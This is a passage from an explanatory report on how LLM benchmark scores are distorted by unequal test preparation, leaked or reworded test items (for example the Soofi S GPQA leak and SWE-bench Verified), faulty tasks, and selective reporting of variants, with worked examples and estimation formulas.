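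Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It rose most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Their earlier disagreement is hard to attribute to models having different strengths, since both tests are supposed to measure much the same skill. Noise doesn't explain the improvement, because average agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly.

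The choice of benchmarks may have slightly increased the agreement between rankings. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, and the rankings on these might have agreed less well with the rest. They also dropped one whose ranking under direct evaluation ran opposite to almost all the others, which made direct evaluation look better.

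A bigger qualification is that the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, a difference that should show up on any reasonable test. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower.

| Parameters (billions) | Average $\tau$, direct evaluation | Average $\tau$, after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
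| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs differently after preparation. Zhang and colleagues consider the lower agreement expected, because size accounts for most of the difference between models. But many buyers are choosing among models of similar size, since size largely determines what a model costs to run. For them, a ranking on one benchmark, even after preparation, is only weak evidence about the ranking on another.

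The Pythia results suggest a second reason for the overall improvement. All eight models learned from the same text, so unequal exposure to the tasks can't explain why benchmarks ranked them so inconsistently under direct evaluation, with an average $\tau$ of 0.25. More likely, many of them scored close to guessing, so their order was random. After preparation, their average $\tau$ was 0.88. The gain across all 61 models therefore probably comes both from removing unequal advantages and from raising weak models to a level where the test can distinguish them.

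Preparation also brought benchmark rankings closer to rankings by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models are pretrained to lower their perplexity, but those with lower perplexity often don't rank higher on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia pages, StackExchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. They left out the Gemma models because their software gave unreliable values for them. The average $\tau$ between perplexity rankings and benchmark rankings was 0.48 under direct evaluation and 0.74 after the researchers fine-tuned the models for both kinds of test.

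For base models, perplexity measured before any fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement, although larger models tend to do better on both measures, which tends to raise $\tau$. It also suggests that perplexity can help choose a base model without fine-tuning every candidate. For instruction-tuned models, the average $\tau$ was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is a poor guide to such models.

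### What "nearly rank one" means

If benchmarks rank models in the same order, they may all measure the same thing. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table has rank one if every score is the product of one number for its model and one number for its benchmark.

The table below uses invented numbers. Models P, Q and R have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and benchmarks X, Y and Z have multipliers of 10, 20 and 15. Each cell shows the score before and after preparation.

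| Model (strength) | X (×10) | Y (×20) | Z (×15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (1) | 8 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 12 → 15 |
| Q (2) | 18 → 20 | 15 → 40 | 28 → 30 |
| R (3) | 27 → 30 | 50 → 60 | 41 → 45 |

After preparation, Q's scores are exactly twice P's and R's are three times P's. The table of scores therefore has rank one, so six numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, reproduce all nine scores, and the models rank in the same order on every benchmark. Before preparation, P had already learned Y's format and Q had not, so P beat Q on Y but lost to it on X and Z, a pattern that one strength per model can't reproduce.

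Real scores never fit this exactly, so Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation among models, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after preparation, while the second fell from 13% to 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component reached 93%. Zhang and colleagues describe the prepared scores as "essentially rank one" and suggest that the other components, which earlier researchers had taken for separate abilities such as reasoning or coding, may partly reflect unequal exposure to the tasks.

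The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The first component tracks pretraining compute, so among models with such different amounts of compute, it would dominate even if the models also had distinct talents. Among the Yi models, which had similar amounts of compute, it accounted for only 67% after preparation. Training each model separately for each benchmark also removes specialization by design. A model whose developer had concentrated on medicine would lose some of its lead once its competitors had trained on the same medical questions. Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* leaves open what the dominant factor is, since data quality and architecture also play a part.

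### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks, such as AIME, have no training split, and for some medical benchmarks an evaluator would have to pay doctors to write the practice answers. Even an existing training set can be a poor match for the test. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, but its auxiliary training set consists largely of reading comprehension. Wang and Heckel therefore devised a form of preparation that uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions and needs almost no answers.

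In the first stage, the model trains on one question whose answer the researchers supply. It makes 32 attempts at a time, and a program rewards the correct ones. An attempt that the program can't parse gets no reward, so the model learns the required format along with the task.

In the second stage, the model practices on the test questions without the answers. It again makes 32 attempts at each question, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. If 14 attempts at a problem end in "12" and the other 18 are scattered among different numbers, training reinforces those 14 attempts. This helps as long as the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer.

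Majority voting can fail badly without the first stage. Wang and Heckel tried it alone with a small Qwen model on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which the model reads a patient's records and diagnoses one of four conditions. The model was soon answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. It received almost the full reward because its attempts nearly always agreed, but its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing. With both stages and one labeled example for each condition, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model.

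Like supervised preparation, the method made model rankings on related benchmarks more similar. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method also took less time than supervised fine-tuning. For a 600-million-parameter model on GSM8K, the whole evaluation took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. However, Wang and Heckel do not recommend it for programming tasks, where agreement among answers is a poor sign of correctness.

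The main comparison used four sets of competition problems: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. With the same preparation, the 27-point average lead of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B variants nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference between models.

The size of the original 27-point gap is somewhat uncertain because it comes from published scores that different teams obtained with different test setups. Setup affects these models' scores a good deal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that just putting the questions into Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the base models' MATH500 scores.

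A similar comparison with a Llama model shows how much a new setup can change a score. Oat-Zero, a fine-tuned variant, had a published MATH500 score of 50.0 but scored 46.3 after preparation, although any effect of the preparation should have been to help it. Its base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. Testing all the models in the same way may explain some of the shrinkage in both comparisons. The training also contributed, since each stage by itself raised the MATH500 score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

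Wang and Heckel also measured how much the results of supervised preparation depend on the data used. They fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its MATH500 accuracy differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection. With their own method, changing the single labeled example moved the score by less than one point. This comparison favors their method somewhat, because replacing one example is a much smaller change than replacing a whole dataset. Scores can also shift without changing how models rank, and an experiment on one model can't show whether different data would reorder them. Still, with differences this large, a prepared score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the preparation data.

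The second stage trains on the test questions, so a model might adapt to those particular questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel prepared models on 250 of the MATH500 problems and tested them on the other 250. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so any adaptation was small. The check can't detect earlier contamination, because leaked problems would appear in both halves.

### Whether preparation reveals ability or teaches it

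Wang and Heckel's conclusion about reasoning depends on the assumption that preparation brought out ability the base model already had. Results with random rewards partly support that assumption. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic checking, describes an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points must have come from something already in the model.

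Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH500 may partly reflect memory of the test. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a set of problems from May 2025, after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed none.

Equal preparation may therefore have closed the MATH500 gap partly by helping the base model recall answers. AIME 2025 is a fairer test, because the Qwen model could not complete any of the exam's problems from their first 60%. Wang and Heckel report a small average gap across all four benchmarks, including AIME 2025, but that exam has only 30 questions.

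*Checking the Checkers* presents three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards and describes the question as unsettled. The first is contamination. The second is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. The third is that strong models can improve under poor rewards.

Reinforcement learning can also teach new skills. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained the Qwen model on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed their estimate of the base model's limit, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement. So a fine-tuned variant can have a real advantage that preparation hides, particularly if the majority vote is usually right.

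One way to reduce this risk is to use much less preparation. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten vectors, which go in front of each question like an instruction. They amount to about 0.0006% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training takes 80 steps, or about a minute and a half.

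The experimenters measured separately whether a response contained the right answer in any form and whether it followed the required format. During training, the share of responses in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, while the share with the right answer stayed flat. In one example, a base model correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells, but then repeated the question and gave other answers, so the scoring program missed the 16. The ten vectors fixed this without improving the model's arithmetic.

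Such light preparation may leave other kinds of familiarity in place, such as the habit of working through a problem step by step, so testing models after both light and heavy preparation would be more informative than testing after either alone. If a gap between models closes after 80 training steps, it probably came from familiarity with the test's format, but if it closes only after tens of thousands of examples, the better model may have had a real skill that the others then learned.

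### Potential and present ability

A score measured after this preparation estimates a model's potential, not its performance as released. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard ranks models by potential for people who intend to train them on their own data. A hospital that installed Gemma-3-1B without further training could expect something like its untrained accuracy of 21.9% on MIMIC-CDM, not the 42.3% it reached after training.

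If leaderboards adopted equal preparation, they would also change what developers gain from training for the test. Chen and colleagues analyze this as a game in which developer $i$ tries to maximize

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

Here $R_{\text{rank}(i)}$ is the reward for the developer's place on the leaderboard, $e_i$ is the amount of extra training it does for the benchmark, and $c(e_i)$ is the cost of that training. The evaluator can add the same amount of preparation, $\Delta$, to every model, so each model's score depends on its capability and on $e_i + \Delta$.

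An outcome is stable, a Nash equilibrium, if no developer can do better by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists when overtaking the next model takes less effort than the higher place is worth, so developers always have a reason to keep trying to overtake each other. Shared preparation increases the effort needed to overtake, because training for a benchmark brings diminishing gains. With enough shared preparation, extra training is no longer worth the effort for any developer, and the ranking follows capability. The proof assumes that a more capable model scores higher after equal training and that catching up doesn't get easier for weaker models at higher scores.

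Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Without shared preparation, 18 extra training steps would have been enough to change the ranking, compared with at least 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps. The larger number comes from extending a fitted curve to more than a hundred times the measured range, so we can conclude only that overtaking becomes much harder. The theory also covers only training on the task. A developer that trains on leaked answers can score higher than task training alone allows, so equal preparation doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

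Outsiders can apply train-before-test only to models they can fine-tune, and some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult. Zhang and colleagues studied only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. They blame the providers for the restriction and argue that wider use of the method would give companies a reason to allow fine-tuning. For a closed model, an evaluator can instead put a few solved examples in the prompt. In the study, five examples raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 after fine-tuning.

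## Training on reworded test items, and checking with new ones

Even if all models were prepared equally for the test, the hypothetical Model B would keep the two points it gained from leaked test items. To detect this gain, an evaluator can search B's training data for copies of the test, or test B on newly written questions, where memorized answers don't help. Searching takes less work but tends to miss reworded copies.

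### How a leaked item raises a score

When a test question and its answer appear together in the pretraining data, the model becomes more likely to give that answer to that question. After enough repetitions, it can give the answer without working it out. A reworded copy has a similar, though usually weaker, effect. It has the same facts, numbers and answer as the original, and language models represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so part of what a model learns from one wording carries over to another.

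The size of the effect depends on how often the test items appear in training and how much other text the model is trained on. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) varied both in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens and included benchmark questions up to 144 times. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study recommended in 2022 for a fixed compute budget, even minor contamination led to overfitting. With more than five times as much text per parameter, models could forget questions they had seen 144 times. Bordt and colleagues also estimated that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training. A leak near the end of training is more worrying because the model has less time to forget it.

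Developers usually search for leaks with a filter that flags any document sharing a long run of words, often 8 or 13, with a test item. Suppose a test item reads, "A train leaves Lyon at 9:40 and arrives in Paris at 11:38. How many minutes does the journey take?" A reworded copy might read, "Departing Lyon at 9:40, a train gets to Paris at 11:38. What is the length of its trip in minutes?" The answer to both is 118, but the longest run of words they share is three, so the copy passes the filter. A three-word filter would catch it, but would also flag an enormous number of unrelated documents.

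In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, describes dropping test documents that shared a 96-character stretch with its training data or whose Jaccard similarity to that data was above a threshold. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct elements that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The two train questions share 10 of 27 distinct words, a similarity of 0.37. A threshold low enough to catch the copy would probably also flag many timetable problems that aren't copies, and a German translation would share little more than the names and numbers. Comparing meanings works better, but it takes a lot of compute for trillions of tokens, and someone still has to decide how similar is too similar.

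Leaks also spread between projects because developers reuse one another's data. Marin, an open project that trains language models, found GSM8K contamination late in training a 32-billion-parameter model. The source was a stored copy of Dolmino, a dataset from the developers of Olmo.

### A reworded GPQA in the training data

A German research consortium released the model Soofi S in July 2026. Later that month, the machine learning researcher Elie Bakouch reported that it had trained for ten epochs, or complete passes, on a lightly reworded version of GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions whose answers experts agree on. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token.

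In a revised report, Droste and colleagues confirmed the leak and explained its cause. They had paraphrased the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German, to make a practice dataset called QA-base. GPQA has no training split, but its test questions are labeled "train" on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it included the test questions. The same mistake added three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, on which the consortium had not reported scores. Limiting access to GPQA's questions does not prevent leaks when a developer downloads them for a practice set.

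The leak was not visible in the training curves. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 over the final part of pretraining, in line with gains on other tests. Droste and colleagues at first attributed the model's science results mainly to its reasoning data. They had also included GPQA in the suite of tests they called "held-out".

The leak's contribution to the 11.1-point rise is unknown. NVIDIA had raised a model's GPQA score by the same amount using newly written questions, so a gain this large is possible without a leak. Comparing Soofi S with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano is more informative, since the two models have the same architecture but different training data. Soofi S led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only 1.1 on MMLU's science questions and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and it trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that much of the GPQA lead came from the leak.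 However, Soofi S also led by 16.8 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, so it may have been better at some kinds of reasoning. GPQA Diamond is also a short test, and the standard error of the 9.6-point difference is nearly 5 points.

The discovery came with a claim that GPQA Diamond accounted for 20% of the model's "Capability Index" and about 70% of its lead. The 20% follows from how Droste and colleagues defined the index. They expressed each of five groups of results as a share of the best model's result, then averaged the shares, and GPQA Diamond was one of the five groups. It also counted slightly toward two others, the English and German averages, so its true weight was a little over 20%.

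The second figure depends on the competitor. Here is the calculation for Nemotron 3 Nano, using the scores in the consortium's original tables and taking "code" to mean the average of HumanEval and MBPP:

| Part of the index | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best model | Soofi S's lead, as % of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 19.2 |
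| English average | 70.1 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| German average | 79.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 5.1 |

The leads average 5.9 points, and GPQA Diamond accounts for 66% of the total. With other reasonable choices of code tests and comparison models, its share is as high as 71%, so the claim holds for the lead over Nemotron 3 Nano. GPQA accounts for only about 20% of the lead over Ministral 3 14B. By these figures, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B was ahead of Soofi S.

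The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the consortium told critics the ranking had not changed and the affected data was a tiny fraction of the total. Nicolas Flores-Herr, an advisor to the project, argued that the open approach had worked, because outsiders could find the problem only if the data was published. That is a fair point, since the same mistake at a company with secret data would probably have gone unnoticed.

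The argument about the tiny fraction is weaker, because a leak can be a very small share of the data and still include every test question ten times. At 300 tokens per question, ten passes over 198 questions come to about 600,000 tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the 6.6 trillion in that phase of training.

The consortium also cited a separate evaluation by the company Ellamind on test data that Ellamind had withheld. According to The Decoder, this evaluation confirmed the results. Testing on withheld data is the right kind of check, but Ellamind belongs to the consortium, and two Ellamind staff members helped run the original evaluation.

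To prevent another leak, Droste and colleagues now check each practice dataset against a list of approved splits and screen the final training data for word sequences that also appear in the tests. Checking the list would have prevented this leak, but the screen might have missed it because the leaked questions were paraphrases and half of the versions were in German.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

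SWE-bench Verified leaked without a faulty practice dataset. Its 500 tasks come from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a problem report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's solution. The real repairs and the release notes that mention them are on the web, where AI developers collect training data.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 older tasks and kept the best. On February 23, 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes faulty tests and contamination.

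OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, looking for faulty tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks turned out to have serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior missing from the description. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

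The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If solving them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for improvement through better programming.

OpenAI also tested for memorized solutions by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the actual fixes, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much about them. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks that they were very unlikely to have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the exact change and its line numbers.

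Contamination matters most on the faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original repair can meet requirements that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

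OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. The evidence for exposure is strong, but it doesn't show how many points exposure added. OpenAI published examples of recall, but not the share of tasks each model could recall. It also said models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but didn't say by how much.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI later reported that leading models' pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after five months, when its July 2026 audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Developers had already noticed memorization. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7 that its "memorization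 screens flag a subset of problems" on Verified, Pro and a multilingual version.

### Estimating inflation with new questions

New questions make it possible to estimate inflation without seeing the training data. Let $P_m$ be a model's score on the public test and $N_m$ its score on a new test of equal difficulty. If the model has memorized public answers, $P_m$ will be higher than $N_m$. In practice, nobody can write a second test of exactly equal difficulty, so the evaluator also gives both tests to models that have not seen the public one. If $P_u$ and $N_u$ are the average scores of these unexposed models, the estimate of inflation is

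$$\hat{I}_m = (P_m - N_m) - (P_u - N_u)$$

In the invented example, Model B scored 60 on the public test and Model A, which had no leaked items, scored 50. Suppose the new test is four points harder for both models and noise doesn't affect either score. Capability and familiarity contributed 56 points to B's public score and 51 to A's, so B scores 52 on the new test and A scores 47.

| | Public test | New test | Difference |
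|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (exposed) | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Model A (unexposed) | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Estimated inflation | | | 5 |

B's scores alone would suggest eight points of inflation. Subtracting A's difference removes the four points due to the harder test and leaves five. The true inflation is 3.5 points, which came from contamination and selection. Selection counts because B's developer chose the variant that had been lucky on the public questions, and this luck doesn't carry over to new ones. The other 1.5 points of the estimate are noise in the two public scores.

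The estimate combines the errors of four scores, so it needs long tests. With 500 questions in each test and scores near 50%, its standard error is about 4.4 points, nearly as large as the estimate. Each test would need about 3,200 questions for an inflation of 3.5 points to be twice the standard error. These figures treat the four scores as independent. The real error is often smaller, because both models answer the same questions and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

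Unexposed models can be hard to find. Models trained before the benchmark was published cannot have seen it, but they are usually much weaker, and a harder test may lower their scores by a different amount than it lowers those of stronger models. For current models, outsiders can seldom rule out exposure. If the comparison models have also seen some of the test, the subtraction removes part of the inflation the evaluator is trying to measure.

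### What studies with new and altered questions found

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the template for this kind of study. It tested models on GSM1k, a set of new word problems commissioned for the study and matched to GSM8K on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the rate at which people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but most leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, so memorization was probably part of the cause.

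Writing 1,000 good problems takes a lot of work, and the new set becomes less reliable once it is public. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 522 problems from a university mathematics competition, avoids both difficulties. For 100 of the problems, it includes programs that change the variables and constants, which can produce any number of versions that no model has seen. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the altered ones. The other 18 models also did worse, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap.

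The drops in that study are good evidence that the original scores overstated how well the models could solve such problems. They measure contamination less reliably, because the study included no models known not to have seen the original problems. When all 19 models do worse, they may all have seen the originals, or the new numbers may make the problems slightly harder. Competition organizers often choose numbers that work out neatly, and changing them can make the calculations longer.

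A third approach uses the date of each question. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems was published, so an evaluator can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ends. The older problems serve as the public test and the later ones as the new test. Contest problems may get harder over time, but an evaluator can see how much by testing a model whose training data ended before both groups appeared. Wu and colleagues also used dates in their study of Qwen, which could complete many MATH500 problems from memory but no problems from May 2025.

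Riddell, Ni and Cohan, whose 2024 study Ganhotra cites, used no new questions. They compared models' performance on the HumanEval and MBPP items most similar to the models' pretraining data with performance on the least similar ones, and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of exposure, because standard exercises appear on many websites and are also easier than unusual ones, so models would do better on them even without having seen those particular items.

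Readers can attempt a rough version of the estimate using the consortium's own tables for Soofi S. The tables include scores on LBPP, a set of programming problems its designers wrote to avoid the leaks affecting older tests.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 73.8 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 67.1 | 32.4 | 34.7 |
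| Ministral 3 14B | 60.9 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2 | 22.4 | 37.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 63.0 | 32.1 | 30.9 |

The other five models have an average difference of 34.3 points, so the formula gives an inflation of 8.5 points for Soofi S on HumanEval. This is not enough to conclude that HumanEval leaked, because each test has only about 160 problems, so the standard error of a comparison between two models is about 7 points. Gemma also has a larger difference than Soofi S when MBPP replaces HumanEval. In addition, LBPP has been public since 2024, and any of the comparison models may have been exposed to the older tests. The result is still a reason to search Soofi S's training data for HumanEval, which the consortium's openness makes possible.

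### Faulty questions and unequal difficulty

Most of the 30-to-40-point differences in that table arise because LBPP is harder than HumanEval. The same is true of SWE-Bench Pro and its predecessor, SWE-Bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes Pro as the more difficult test, with problems in four programming languages, while Verified has only Python. A model could therefore score 80% on Verified and 50% on Pro even if its Verified score isn't inflated.

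Subtracting the difference for unexposed models corrects for this only if the harder test lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which it often doesn't. Models that solve nearly all or almost none of the items on both tests lose little, and models in between lose the most. The unexposed models should therefore be about as capable as the model under study.

Faulty questions are common and cause a similar bias. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major problem, such as a wrong answer key or an impossible instruction, in 25.7% of them. The share was about 13% in mathematics and over 40% in medicine and in AI safety. Removing these tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

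Some of these reports are surely mistaken. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix, but only 58% of its reports clearly matched one of those faults. Wang and colleagues checked 11 of the remaining reports by hand and judged eight clearly correct. The true rate of faulty tasks may well be lower than 25.7%, but it is not negligible.

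The fault rates from OpenAI's two audits can show how much faults might bias the estimate. Suppose that 16.4% of the public test is faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, and 30% of the new test, as in SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose also that the tests are otherwise equally hard, no model has seen either, and no model can solve a faulty task. A model that solves 80% of sound tasks will score 66.9 on the public test and 56.0 on the new one, a difference of 10.9 points. A weaker model that solves 50% of sound tasks will score 41.8 and 35.0, a difference of 6.8. With the weaker model as the comparison, the formula gives 4.1 points of inflation for the stronger one, even though its score isn't inflated.

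Faults can also hide inflation. If the new test has fewer faulty tasks than the public one, an exposed model's score may hold steady because its gains on sounder tasks offset the points it loses without memorized answers. Evaluators should therefore audit both tests to the same standard and compute the estimate on the sound tasks. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset, along with the results of audits and leakage checks. The faulty tasks are still worth keeping for a separate test, because a model that solves many tasks with hidden requirements has probably seen the solutions. OpenAI first noticed contamination in GPT-5.2 this way.

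### New questions in a familiar format

In the worked example, B's extra familiarity with multiple choice added five points to its score. The estimate included none of them, because the new test was also multiple choice and the familiarity helped equally on both. A result of zero therefore means that a model has not memorized the public questions, but not that its lead reflects the capability the test's designers wanted to measure.

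To measure familiarity as well, the evaluator has to change the format or give every model the same preparation. Changing the format can be as simple as replacing lettered options with cloze scoring. Preparing A and B equally and then testing them on new questions would remove the effects of familiarity, contamination and selection, and the two models would tie. Models can also develop a subtler familiarity with the quirks of the software that extracts text from their training documents, so Magic used different software for the documents in its private tests.

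Testing models on private work goes further, because both the questions and the type of task are new. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable averaged 82% on the staff tasks and Astra averaged 65%.

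The 17-point gap is not an estimate of inflation in Astra's benchmark scores, because two models with the same average on an index can have different strengths, and Epoch's staff tasks draw on abilities that the index may hardly measure. In research tasks, for instance, Epoch found that models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A test with short, checkable answers would not reveal either weakness. To estimate inflation, Epoch would need new questions like those in its index, and some models that had not seen the old questions. Whatever the cause of the gap, someone choosing a model for research work has good reason to give the staff tasks more weight than the tied index scores.

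## Choosing which variant, test setup and score to publish

The 1.5 points that the hypothetical Model B gained from selection were entirely luck. Developers also choose among variants that really differ and among ways of running the test, and gains from those choices can persist when the model is retested.

### How the best of many scores exceeds the average

Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants of equal ability, and each score contains independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Measure the errors in units of $\sigma$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one error falls below $x$. The largest of the $N$ errors is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^N$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and its mean is

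$$a_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. On average, the best score exceeds the variants' true ability by $a_N \sigma$. A computer can evaluate the integral for any $N$:

| Variants tested ($N$) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum ($a_N$) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

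The first few variants inflate the best score the most. With ten variants, the best score is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high, and ninety more variants add only one more standard deviation. With 27 variants, the number Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4, the best score is on average 2.0 standard deviations too high.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is often false on a fixed benchmark because near-identical variants answer the same questions and tend to be lucky on the same ones. If the errors of any two variants have correlation $\rho$, the gain shrinks to $a_N \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. On a leaderboard based on votes, different users ask each variant different questions, so the errors are closer to independent.

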